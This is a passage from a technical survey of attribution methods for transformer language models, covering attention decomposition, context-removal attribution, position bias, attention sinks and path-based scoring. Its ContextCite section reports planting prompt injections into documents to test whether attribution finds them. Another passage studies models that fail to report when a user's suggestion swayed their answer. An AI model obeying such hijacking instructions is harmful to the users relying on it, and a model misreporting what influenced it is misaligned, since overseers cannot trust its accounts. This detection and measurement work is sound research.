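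The decomposition explains attention scores but not the weights that softmax produces from them. Softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a token can receive a high weight because the others scored low, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features in the keys drew attention to the right option, and that moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. But error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens, so they could not fully work out how the model computed those features.

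### Labelling paths by key, query and value

Transcoders and autoencoders need training for each model. In May 2026, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, proposed a method called UNPACK that works on the original heads and neurons and needs a single forward pass, with no gradients or interventions. It divides up the credit for a prediction as follows:

1. Write the final vector as a sum of the outputs of all heads and perceptrons, and score each output by how much it raises the target word's logit above the vocabulary average.
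2. Split a head's score among the positions that it read, according to each position's attention weight and how closely its value aligns with what the head wrote.
3. Divide each share equally between the value, the key and the query, and pass it to the earlier components that produced them.
4. Treat a perceptron in the same way, with its neurons in place of positions.
5. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

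Each path has a label for every read. For example, one path on the task with Mary and John runs from the repeated name, through the first perceptron, into the value of a steering head at the last position. These labels add information that Information Flow Routes lacks, since its routes follow only values and cannot show that one component suppresses another. However, giving each branch a third of the credit is a convention.

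Chen and colleagues tested six variants on 100 prompts of this task with GPT-2 Small. The best variant ranked the indirect object, the correct answer, above every other token on 97% of prompts. The table shows how often each group of variants ranked it first, with and without the start-of-text token in the ranking.

| Branches traced | Answer ranked first | Answer ranked first, ignoring the start token |
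|---|---|---|
| Keys only (three variants) | 1–21% | 38–58% |
| Keys, queries and values (three variants) | 51–97% | 98–99% |

Following all three branches made the largest difference. Among the variants that did so, the gap between 51% and 97% came almost entirely from two of them assigning credit to the start token, which attracts attention much as BERT's separators do. The best variant discounts this token in step 2.

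The 97% is limited evidence for the method, because the model copies the answer from the prompt, and any method that follows copied content should rank that name highly. Chen and colleagues also explained the logit of the wrong name relative to the right one. The first mention of the wrong name received 22.2% of the credit and the second received 7.3%. In control prompts without a repeated name, the name in the second position received 23.9% of the credit for its own logit. This fits the known circuit, in which the second mention triggers suppression of the repeated name. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

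UNPACK also recovered three known connections between groups of heads, with the expected heads appearing in at least 95% of traces. But Chen and colleagues looked only at the branch where earlier work had placed each connection, and they excluded heads in the first layer. They acknowledge that without such guidance, early components accumulate high scores simply because many paths run through them.

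A later version of the paper adds a second known circuit, which completes a range of years. It also compares the strength the method assigns to each component with the damage from cutting that component's connections. In the Pythia models, the rank correlations within a layer were 0.72 to 0.86 for effects through attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for effects through perceptrons. This comparison tests the strengths that the method calculates first, not the complete paths. Because both circuits were already known, they don't show how well the method would work on a task that nobody has explained.

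### Sparse attention and replacement heads

Another response is to simplify the attention before tracing it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every attention edge in existing models a binary gate whose probability of being open depends on the query and the key. They then continued training the models to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges while its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44% while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29.

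Draye and colleagues compared attribution graphs for the original and the sparse GPT-2. To account for 90% of an average edge, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Features for "opposite" contributed to these heads' keys at "large", which helped direct attention there. Computing the attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours.

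These graphs describe the retrained model, which may not solve the task the same way the original does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the extra training as the main limitation of the approach. A token whose gate is closed can still influence the output. The gates act after the softmax, so the blocked token still affects how much weight the others receive, and changing the token could open its gate.

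*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lorsa, a replacement for attention layers that leaves the original model unchanged. Lorsa reproduces an attention layer with sparsely active units that are meant to be easier to interpret than the original heads, since one head may do several jobs and several heads may share one. He and colleagues combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit, but the model was too small to show more interesting behaviour.

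In April 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released such a combination for Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs include the attention units as nodes and list the query and key features that contributed most to where each unit attended, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. However, replacing attention as well as perceptrons can add to the errors. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues tried a different learned replacement for attention layers and set it aside because errors accumulated across layers until error terms dominated the graphs.

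## Removing context and learning to predict the effect, from 2024

An attribution graph traces one prediction through a model's internals, but often it is enough to know which parts of the prompt a response depended on, for example to check a chatbot's summary against the original document. An experimenter can find this out by removing parts of the document and recomputing the probability of the same response. There are too many combinations to test them all, since a document with 98 sentences has about $3\times10^{29}$ subsets.

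### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effect of every sentence from a few dozen random subsets:

1. Generate a response from the full context and choose a statement in it to explain.
2. Draw a random subset of the context's sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
3. Give the model only those sentences and record the probability $p$ that it now assigns to the original statement.
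4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the statement from which sentences were present:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was present and 0 if not. The coefficient $w_j$ is the sentence's attribution. The fit uses lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and so sets most of them to zero.

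This works with few runs because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. One example in the paper fits 98 sentences with 32 runs. Attribution still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs can be used for every statement in the response.

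Leave-one-out, the older alternative, needs one model run per sentence. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation, for instance by using a smaller model to discard most of the sentences first.

### Deletion curves and planted evidence

Deletion tests remove inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and track the output. Suppose a context has three sentences, and removing them one by one lowers the probability of the response from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1. The RISE deletion score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of sentences removed, which is 0.33 here. A worse ranking might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, with an area of 0.67, so a lower score is better.

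RISE depends only on the order of the scores. The MAS score (magnitude-aligned scoring) adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores do not match the measured effects. In the better ranking above, removing the first sentence causes 75% of the total drop, so MAS would penalize a method that gave that sentence 99% of the credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two related measures. The first is the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The second, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether the scores also work for arbitrary groups of sentences. It is the rank correlation, across new random subsets, between the summed scores of the sentences in each subset and the actual probability of the response given that subset.

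ContextCite was tested with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on news summaries and two question-answering datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and averaged attention, and more runs improved it further. Averaged attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of random removals less well when the units were single words instead of sentences, possibly because a statement depends on more words than sentences, and words depend more on one another than sentences do.

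Another test checks whether a method finds evidence whose location is already known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to hijack the response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, in 85% of 22 algorithmically optimised attacks on the same model, and in 90 of 91 optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B.

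Such tests can count a correct attribution as a failure. In one case, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, as the attack intended, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's death instead of the planted text. The model also refused without the attack, so the attribution was right and the test's assumed answer was wrong.

### Two sentences with the same fact

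One-at-a-time removal fails when the context repeats itself, as Xu and colleagues found with duplicated prompts. Suppose that sentences A and B state the same fact, and that the response has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if neither is. The last column is the prediction of the best-fitting linear model, ignoring the lasso penalty:

| Sentences present | Probability | Log-odds | Linear prediction |
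|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| A only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Leave-one-out compares the first row with the second and third, finds no difference, and scores both sentences zero. The linear model gives each a coefficient of 2.2, because A affects the log-odds only in the half of the runs that lack B. It correctly predicts that removing both lowers the log-odds by 4.4, but wrongly predicts that removing either one alone lowers them by 2.2.

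Random removal works less well as the number of copies grows. If any one of five sentences is enough, a random subset leaves out all five only once in 32 runs on average, and there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs leaves them all out. In that case, the runs provide no evidence to ContextCite that any of the five mattered. Even with enough runs, each coefficient would be only about 0.27.

The error reverses when a response needs both sentences. Removing either one then destroys it, so leave-one-out credits each with the full effect.

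Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with repeated information and suggest holding back a few runs to check the fit. They also point out that ContextCite can miss indirect influence within a response. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence follows from the first. ContextCite keeps the first sentence while it removes parts of the document, so the age may appear not to depend on the document.

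### Learning how much each head counts

ContextCite has to repeat its runs for every new response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do the runs once per model and use them to learn how informative each attention head is. Their method, AT2, scores source $j$, which may be a token or a sentence, as

$$\tau_j = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar a^{\,\ell h}_j$$

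Here $\bar a^{\,\ell h}_j$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's weight. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random removals in each of 2,000 examples, for a total of 64,000 forward passes. They removed a token by blocking all attention to it in every layer and head, much as in attention knockout. They then chose the coefficients whose summed scores correlated best with the measured log-odds of the responses.

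AT2 can analyze a new response without removing any context, because it uses the attention weights the model computed while generating that response. Even when the software has not stored the weights and must recompute them, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of removing context about as well as a separate linear model fitted to each response using many removals. It beat gradients and averaged attention on both models, and averaged attention did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. On questions that require two passages among many distractors, keeping only the passages AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers.

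AT2 is a constructive answer to Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance. It shows that the attention weights of many heads can together predict the effect of removing text, provided that each head's contribution is set using measured effects.

The result does not show that attention weights explain the computation, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim only to predict the effects of removal. A head can get a high coefficient because it tends to attend to useful text, even if what it copies has no effect on the response. The scores also include only direct attention from the response's tokens, while removing a source blocks indirect routes as well. If information reaches the response through the question's tokens, AT2 can detect it only when some head's direct attention happens to follow the same source. AT2 also has the same trouble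 with redundancy as ContextCite.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. It uses each head's attention to an image region to predict the effect of removing that region.

### Different ways of removing words

A deletion test depends on what the experimenter does with the removed text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this choice matters in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, avoiding words that would give away the answer. They then calculated how much of the prediction survived:

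$$\frac{s_{\text{kept}} - s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, given the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text. The win rate is how often the chosen tokens did better than random sets of the same size, using 50 random sets per text. A method no better than chance would score about 50%.

In one example, an attribution selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" from "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The full sentence scores 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty one scores 0.50. Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, which keeps 79% of the signal, and a win rate of 92%. Replacing them instead gives a score of 0.61, which keeps only 39%, and a win rate of 68%.

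The table gives measured win rates for averaged attention weights.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long movie reviews (IMDB) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long movie reviews (IMDB) | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, short movie reviews (SST-2) | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference (e-SNLI) | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the operator, the method used to remove text. On short texts, deletion gave higher win rates than replacement in about two-thirds of the comparisons. On long reviews, replacement gave higher rates for most models, probably because deleting 80% of a review leaves badly broken text.

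The largest gap, 44 percentage points, is not typical. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching the operator moved attention across the 55% threshold for positive evidence. So the choice of operator usually made little difference to the verdict, but nobody could have predicted where it would make a large one.

In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method beat random tokens less than half the time, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In Llama 3.1, for example, gradients sometimes ranked "a" above the adjectives in a movie review. A raw deletion score would not show this, because removing most of a text changes the output whichever words are removed.

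Unfamiliar inputs can make the result almost meaningless. In a smaller test on GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when the other words were deleted, but 12.9% when they were replaced with an "unknown" symbol, which GPT-2 had not learned to treat as missing text.

### Second-order effects

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to improve on gradients by adding second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. Their score for input token $i$ is

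$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The factor $M_i$ combines attention rollout with the lengths of the value vectors. $S_i$ estimates the second derivatives of the target word's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, and $I_i$ measures how much the model's predictions change when the token is masked. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

Second derivatives help where an output is at a peak or in a valley. For $x^2$ at $x=0$, the gradient is 0 but the second derivative is 2. Second derivatives do not help on a flat stretch, although Pramanik and colleagues use one as their example: $\log(1+e^z)$ where $z$ is far below zero. At $z=-10$, both derivatives are about 0.000045. Raising $z$ to 0 increases the function by 0.69, but an estimate based on both derivatives predicts 0.003. In such cases, HETA has to rely on its masking term.

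Redundancy is also a problem for the masking term, because HETA masks one token at a time. Second derivatives that link two different tokens could show that one makes the other unnecessary, but the published estimator uses only derivatives within each token's own embedding.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1. The first three columns show how far the output shifts when tokens are perturbed according to their scores, and higher is better. The last column shows whether the method credits a science passage that contains the answer to a question instead of an unrelated story placed before it. ReAgent is an earlier method that treats the model as a black box.

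| Method | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio | Science passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.28 |
| Attention rollout | −1.48 | −1.48 | −1.48 | −0.39 |
| ReAgent | 1.55 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 3.78 |
| HETA | 9.9 | 8.6 | 3.70 | 5.10 |

HETA leads by a wide margin, and removing any of its three parts lowered its scores. The results call for caution, though. Two of the older methods have identical scores on three different datasets, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The last column is supposed to be the share of credit on the science passage minus the share on the story, which cannot exceed 1 because both are shares of the same total. The column contains larger numbers, so it must follow some other formula.

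The science test also assumes that the model used the passage. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which a large model can answer from memory. If it does, ContextCite should give the passage a low score, because it measures how much the answer depends on the passage, and the test would count that low score as an error.

Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA takes more time and memory than competing methods, especially on long texts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they computed second derivatives only in the last six layers.

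### Training a model on the removals

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs proposed changing the model instead of the attribution method. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions, such as masking input tokens, and a tolerance $\xi$. A faithful attribution must satisfy two conditions:

- Agreement: for every intervention in the family, the change in the output that the scores predict differs from the measured change by at most $\xi$.
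- Validity: the model's training included the kind of altered input that the interventions produce.

Under this definition, the results from *ICE* are not a contradiction, since one attribution can be faithful for deletion and unfaithful for replacement. The definition also shows how much error redundancy causes. In the example with sentences A and B, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the log-odds by 4.4. No additive scores can match all three results. The best fit gives each sentence a score of 1.46 and is off by 1.46 for every removal, so no smaller tolerance is possible for a family that includes all three removals.

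To meet the validity condition, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies randomly during training, so the model is trained on many inputs with missing words, which makes the mask a natural way to represent a missing word. They computed token scores with integrated gradients, starting from the mask's embedding. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

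Training on masks makes masking a fairer test, but it does not guarantee that token scores will predict the effects of masking. The four measures that Madsen and colleagues use to track interpretability do not test this, because they all concern human-readable concepts inside the model. Integrated gradients also evaluates the model on blends of the mask's embedding and the real token's embedding. Even this model did not see such blends in training, where each position held one embedding or the other.

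Developers can also train a model to report which information its answer depends on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ask models to end each answer by naming the supplied information it relied on, or "none". To check these statements, they remove one piece of information and sample four new answers. A piece counts as influential if the original answer matches it and at most one new answer does. It counts as non-influential if the original answer does not match it or at least three new answers do.

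The statements are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential pieces of context, so guessing gives 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on questions that came with a user's suggestion. When the suggestion had changed their answer, most of the models rarely reported it. GPT-5 mini reported an influence in 71% of the cases where the suggestion mattered, but also in 65% of those where it did not.

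Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on their own answers, correcting only the final statement to match the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B's score for the final statement rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When the model was trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 for the reasoning, but its score for the final statement barely changed, at 0.50.

A model could achieve much of this score without self-knowledge, because crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. It is more telling that the trained models could still separate influential from non-influential suggestions when the answer agreed with them, since that rule is no better than guessing in those cases.

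The improvement transferred partly to kinds of information absent from the training data, but only after training on several kinds. Training on user suggestions alone made the statements about other sources less accurate. The labels come from removing one piece at a time, so two documents with the same fact would both be labeled non-influential, which would teach the model to answer "none" in such cases.

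## Why scores that sum every path favour early tokens, from 2024

Researchers can also use removal experiments to judge scores that take less compute and use only the attention weights from a single run. When Jantsch and colleagues tested rollout this way on a language model, it did badly, falling below random on factual recall. One likely reason is the causal mask, which gives early tokens far more routes to the output than late ones.

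### Counting routes

Suppose a token is $d$ positions before the output position in a model with $L$ layers. At each layer, its content either stays where it is or moves forward by some number of positions, and the moves must add up to $d$. The number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

With two layers and $d=2$, the result is 3, which matches the three paths from A to C in the three-token example. With 28 layers, the previous token has 28 paths to the output and a token 100 positions back has about $3\times10^{27}$. The token at the output position has only one path, which stays at that position through every layer.

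Most of these routes contain weak edges, so having many of them does not guarantee a large influence. But rollout adds only positive terms, so early tokens score higher regardless of their content unless attention falls steeply enough with distance to offset the growing number of routes.

### Squeezing a text into one vector

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, studied how this structure affects the final vector at the last position. They took the term over-squashing from research on graph neural networks, where it means that information gets lost when too much of it must pass through a fixed-size vector. They proved that the final vector's sensitivity to an input token is at most a constant times the sum, over all routes from that token, of the product of each route's weights. This upper bound therefore tends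 to be higher for early tokens, though their actual influence can be far below it.

They also proved that some long texts become indistinguishable to the model. If a text ends in a repeated token, adding one more copy changes the final vector less and less as the text grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. Eventually the change is smaller than the rounding error of the computer's number format. In the open model Gemma 7B, this happened after about 50 repeated digits, and putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

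Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, then a leading model, to copy either the first digit of a sequence with a 0 followed by many 1s, or the last digit of a sequence with many 1s followed by a 0. Copying the last digit was harder, and the model already failed at about 300 digits. This is consistent with earlier tokens having more routes to the output. But a hint that the digit might not be a 1 helped considerably, so the model's structure alone did not make the task impossible.

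### Depth, residual connections and the U-shape

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed attention-only networks without residual connections. They proved that as such a network gets deeper, the share of every position's vector that comes from the first token approaches 100%. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, while every other position gives the first token at least a little attention in every layer.

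The effect appears even in a text of three tokens. Suppose each position divides its attention equally among the positions it can read. The table shows what the last position's vector consists of after five layers, for different mixes of attention and residual connection in each layer's output.

| Attention's share of each layer | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.2% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
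| 50% | 65.7% | 21.1% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 16.1% | 13.1% | 70.8% |

With no residual connection, the first token has almost all of the share after five layers. When attention supplies only a tenth of each layer, the last token keeps most of its own content and the middle token has the smallest share, so the profile is U-shaped.

Many models make attention fall with distance, which counteracts the bias towards early tokens. Wu and colleagues considered subtracting $m$ from the attention score for each position of distance. They estimate that, over $t$ layers, accumulated influence peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With $m=0.5$, attention in a single layer falls by about 39% per position, but the estimated peak after 28 layers is about 43 positions back.

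Experiments on small trained networks confirmed that depth increases the preference for early items even when the training data favour no position. However, accuracy became U-shaped only when the training data had answers at the beginning and end, so the architecture is not the only cause.

In large language models, influence does not collapse onto the first token as the attention-only theory predicts. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by multiplying the layers together as in rollout, but using the measured share that attention contributes to each layer. In their theory, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while residual connections and any positional encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards the end. A constant share of attention, however small, still leads to collapse in an infinitely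 deep network, but real models have far too few layers to reach that point.

They compared the predicted profiles with the average gradient at each position, using ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured error as the average distance the influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error was 0.09 with the measured shares, 0.60 with rollout's fixed half-and-half split and 0.62 without residual connections, so rollout's split was almost as bad as ignoring those connections. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that a layer of BERT mixes positions much less than rollout assumes.

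The U-shape may not require training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived a formula for models with random weights, in which attention is nearly uniform. For an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the formula matched the ranking of gradients by position with a correlation of 0.99. The trained version kept the overall U-shape but added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

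In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) add that neither the causal mask nor residual connections guarantee a U-shape on their own. The table above shows that the two together may not produce one either, because the shape depends on how strongly attention mixes the positions.

These theories describe the average influence of tokens over many texts, so they cannot identify which token mattered in a particular prompt. They also concern influence rather than performance. Language models tend to use information in the middle of a long text less well, a problem known as "lost in the middle", but Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and this problem for future work.

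### Attention sinks

Trained models often give the first token very large attention weights, even when it only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version.

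These weights usually carry little content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than other tokens', as with BERT's separators. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest.

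Barbero and colleagues argue that such nearly empty reads are useful because repeated mixing would otherwise make the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through Gemma 7B without the start marker than with it. They also found that small models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had strong ones.

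The result for Gemma may partly reflect the unfamiliar conditions in which the model was tested. In another of their experiments, removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in a model trained with it always in first place.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces sinks to the averaging of value vectors. Averaging reduces the variance of the result at later positions, while the first position attends only to itself and keeps its full variance. A few very active neurons then amplify the difference. Li and colleagues created sinks at other positions by changing the attention mask or by increasing the variance of a chosen token's vector. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), high learning rates and strong weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, also produce stronger sinks.

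Because rollout ignores value vectors, the first token's score is raised both by the many paths that lead back to it and by large attention weights that transfer almost nothing. Rollout also counts attention to a sink as mixing, whereas experiments by Barbero and colleagues suggest that this attention is a way to avoid mixing.

### What intermediate tokens have already absorbed

In January 2026, Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, divided a token's influence on a later position into the direct read and what they call the runway, which consists of all the routes through tokens in between. Let $h_s^{(\ell)}$ be the earlier token's vector at layer $\ell$, and $h_t^{(\ell+r)}$ the later position's vector $r$ layers further up. They prove that

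$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t^{(\ell+r)}}{\partial h_s^{(\ell)}} \right\rVert \le C^r \left( \prod_{k=0}^{r-1} \left(I + A^{(\ell+k)}\right) \right)_{ts}$$

Here $A$ contains each layer's attention weights, $I$ is the residual connection, and $C$ limits how much the rest of a layer can amplify a change. Expanding the product gives one term for each path. The right-hand side is rollout without the rescaling, used to bound sensitivity from above rather than estimate it.

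Separating off the last layer shows what the later position can control. Apart from what it already holds, it receives

$$\sum_w A_{tw}\, P_{ws}$$

where $A_{tw}$ is its attention to position $w$, and $P_{ws}$ is the limit on what $w$ has already absorbed from $s$. It can attend less to $s$ directly. But when it attends to $w$, it cannot use its attention weights to take some of $w$'s vector and leave out the part that came from $s$. Nor can softmax reduce any weight to exactly zero.

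The problem is greatest for content that all the neighbouring vectors share. Suppose two positions have attention scores of 2 and 1, which become weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If both vectors absorb the same extra content and this adds 5 to each score, the scores become 7 and 6 but the weights do not change. Since the weights add up to 1, the head passes on the shared content in full whatever the weights are. Lee and Clark suggest that redundant information can build up in this way from layer to layer.

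The argument shows only that the attention weights cannot filter out shared content. The value matrix could still discard it, and later perceptrons or normalization could change it. The bound also treats the attention weights as independent of the vectors, although a change in $s$ can change those weights.

As a remedy, Lee and Clark reduce each position's attention to tokens that resemble the token just before that position, assuming that the runway already carries their content. They trained models with 450 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested them on finding a five-digit number in texts of 1,280 tokens. The modified model succeeded more than 60% of the time and the standard one less than 20%. The gain was small on ordinary text of the training length, and the modification made training 31% slower. The improvement is indirect evidence for their explanation, because similarity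 to the previous token only roughly approximates what the runway carries.

### RIFT scores only the best route

One alternative to a score distorted by the number of routes is to count only the strongest route. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed RIFT, which uses the same edges as rollout but treats the attention graph as an electrical network. An edge with weight $c$ has resistance $1/c$, and a route's resistance is the sum of its edges' resistances. A token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its lowest-resistance route.

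In the three-token example, A's route through B has a resistance of $1/0.45 + 1/0.45 = 4.4$, while its other two routes have resistances of 41 and 42. A's score is therefore $1/4.4$, or about 0.225. A single weak edge is enough to rule out a route, because an edge with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the route's resistance.

The number of routes is astronomical, but a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best one for every token in a single pass:

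1. Start after the last layer. Give the answer position a remaining resistance of 0 and every other position infinity.
2. Go down one layer. For each position $j$, consider every position $i$ that could read it, and add the resistance of that edge to the remaining resistance at $i$.
3. Keep the smallest total as the remaining resistance at $j$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to the input tokens, then take 1 divided by each token's result.

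This took between 0.9 and 3.4 milliseconds per prompt, whereas replacing every token and rerunning the model took several seconds.

Jin and colleagues also proved that when all edges are equally strong, rollout grows with the number of routes and flow grows in proportion to $d+1$, but RIFT gives every token the same score. Real edges differ in strength, yet flow still favours early tokens. A token's content can reach the answer position in the last layer only from the token's own position or a later one, so its flow cannot exceed the combined capacity of those last-layer edges. Moving the token earlier adds edges and raises the limit. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, every token's flow equalled this limit, so its score depended on its position and the last layer's attention, not on how strongly any intermediate token had attended to it.

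### Testing RIFT against replaced tokens

The tests covered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Most prompts contained records such as "river: M" among unrelated prose, and the model had to give the letter for a given word. Some required two lookups, and others listed two letters for the same word, of which the model had to give the first. In another 128 prompts, the model had to give one word from a Wikipedia paragraph in SQuAD.

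Jin and colleagues replaced each of 12 tokens in every prompt with a random token of the same kind, repeated this with a different replacement, and averaged the sizes of the two effects on the answer's score. They fixed the code, the sample sizes and the criterion for success before measuring these effects on 576 held-out prompts, divided into nine datasets. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the average effect, followed by how well the effects of the two replacements agreed.

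| Task | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness to the answer position | Agreement of the two replacements | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.62 | 283 |
| Two lookups | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 34 |
| First of two values | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 131 |
| SQuAD | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 128 |

RIFT's correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across datasets, and no baseline exceeded 0.37. Closeness did well on two lookups only because those prompts placed the relevant records just before the question. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 77% to 96% as high as the correlation between the two replacements' effects, so RIFT captured much of what one noisy experiment could predict.

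In the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout also followed position closely in all four models, but it favoured early tokens only when computed over enough layers. When Jin and colleagues used just the first two layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, it favoured late tokens. The measured effects were almost unrelated to position. This does not contradict the U-shaped averages, because the experimenters chose which tokens to compare within each prompt and placed the relevant ones in many positions.

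It is less clear how much of RIFT's success depends on finding routes. Scoring each token by its strongest attention weight from the answer position in any layer, which involves no route, trailed RIFT by only 0.11 and 0.07 on the two SQuAD datasets, while rollout trailed by 0.40 and 0.30. So most of the gain over rollout came from looking for one strong attention weight instead of adding up many weak ones. Scoring a route by its weakest edge alone tied with RIFT on four of the nine datasets.

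Much of the correlation also comes from separating relevant words from filler. On the artificial tasks, a score that marked every word in the relevant records would have had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. On SQuAD, RIFT did better than a similar score, and its correlations with the effects of the remaining words were still 0.44 and 0.42.

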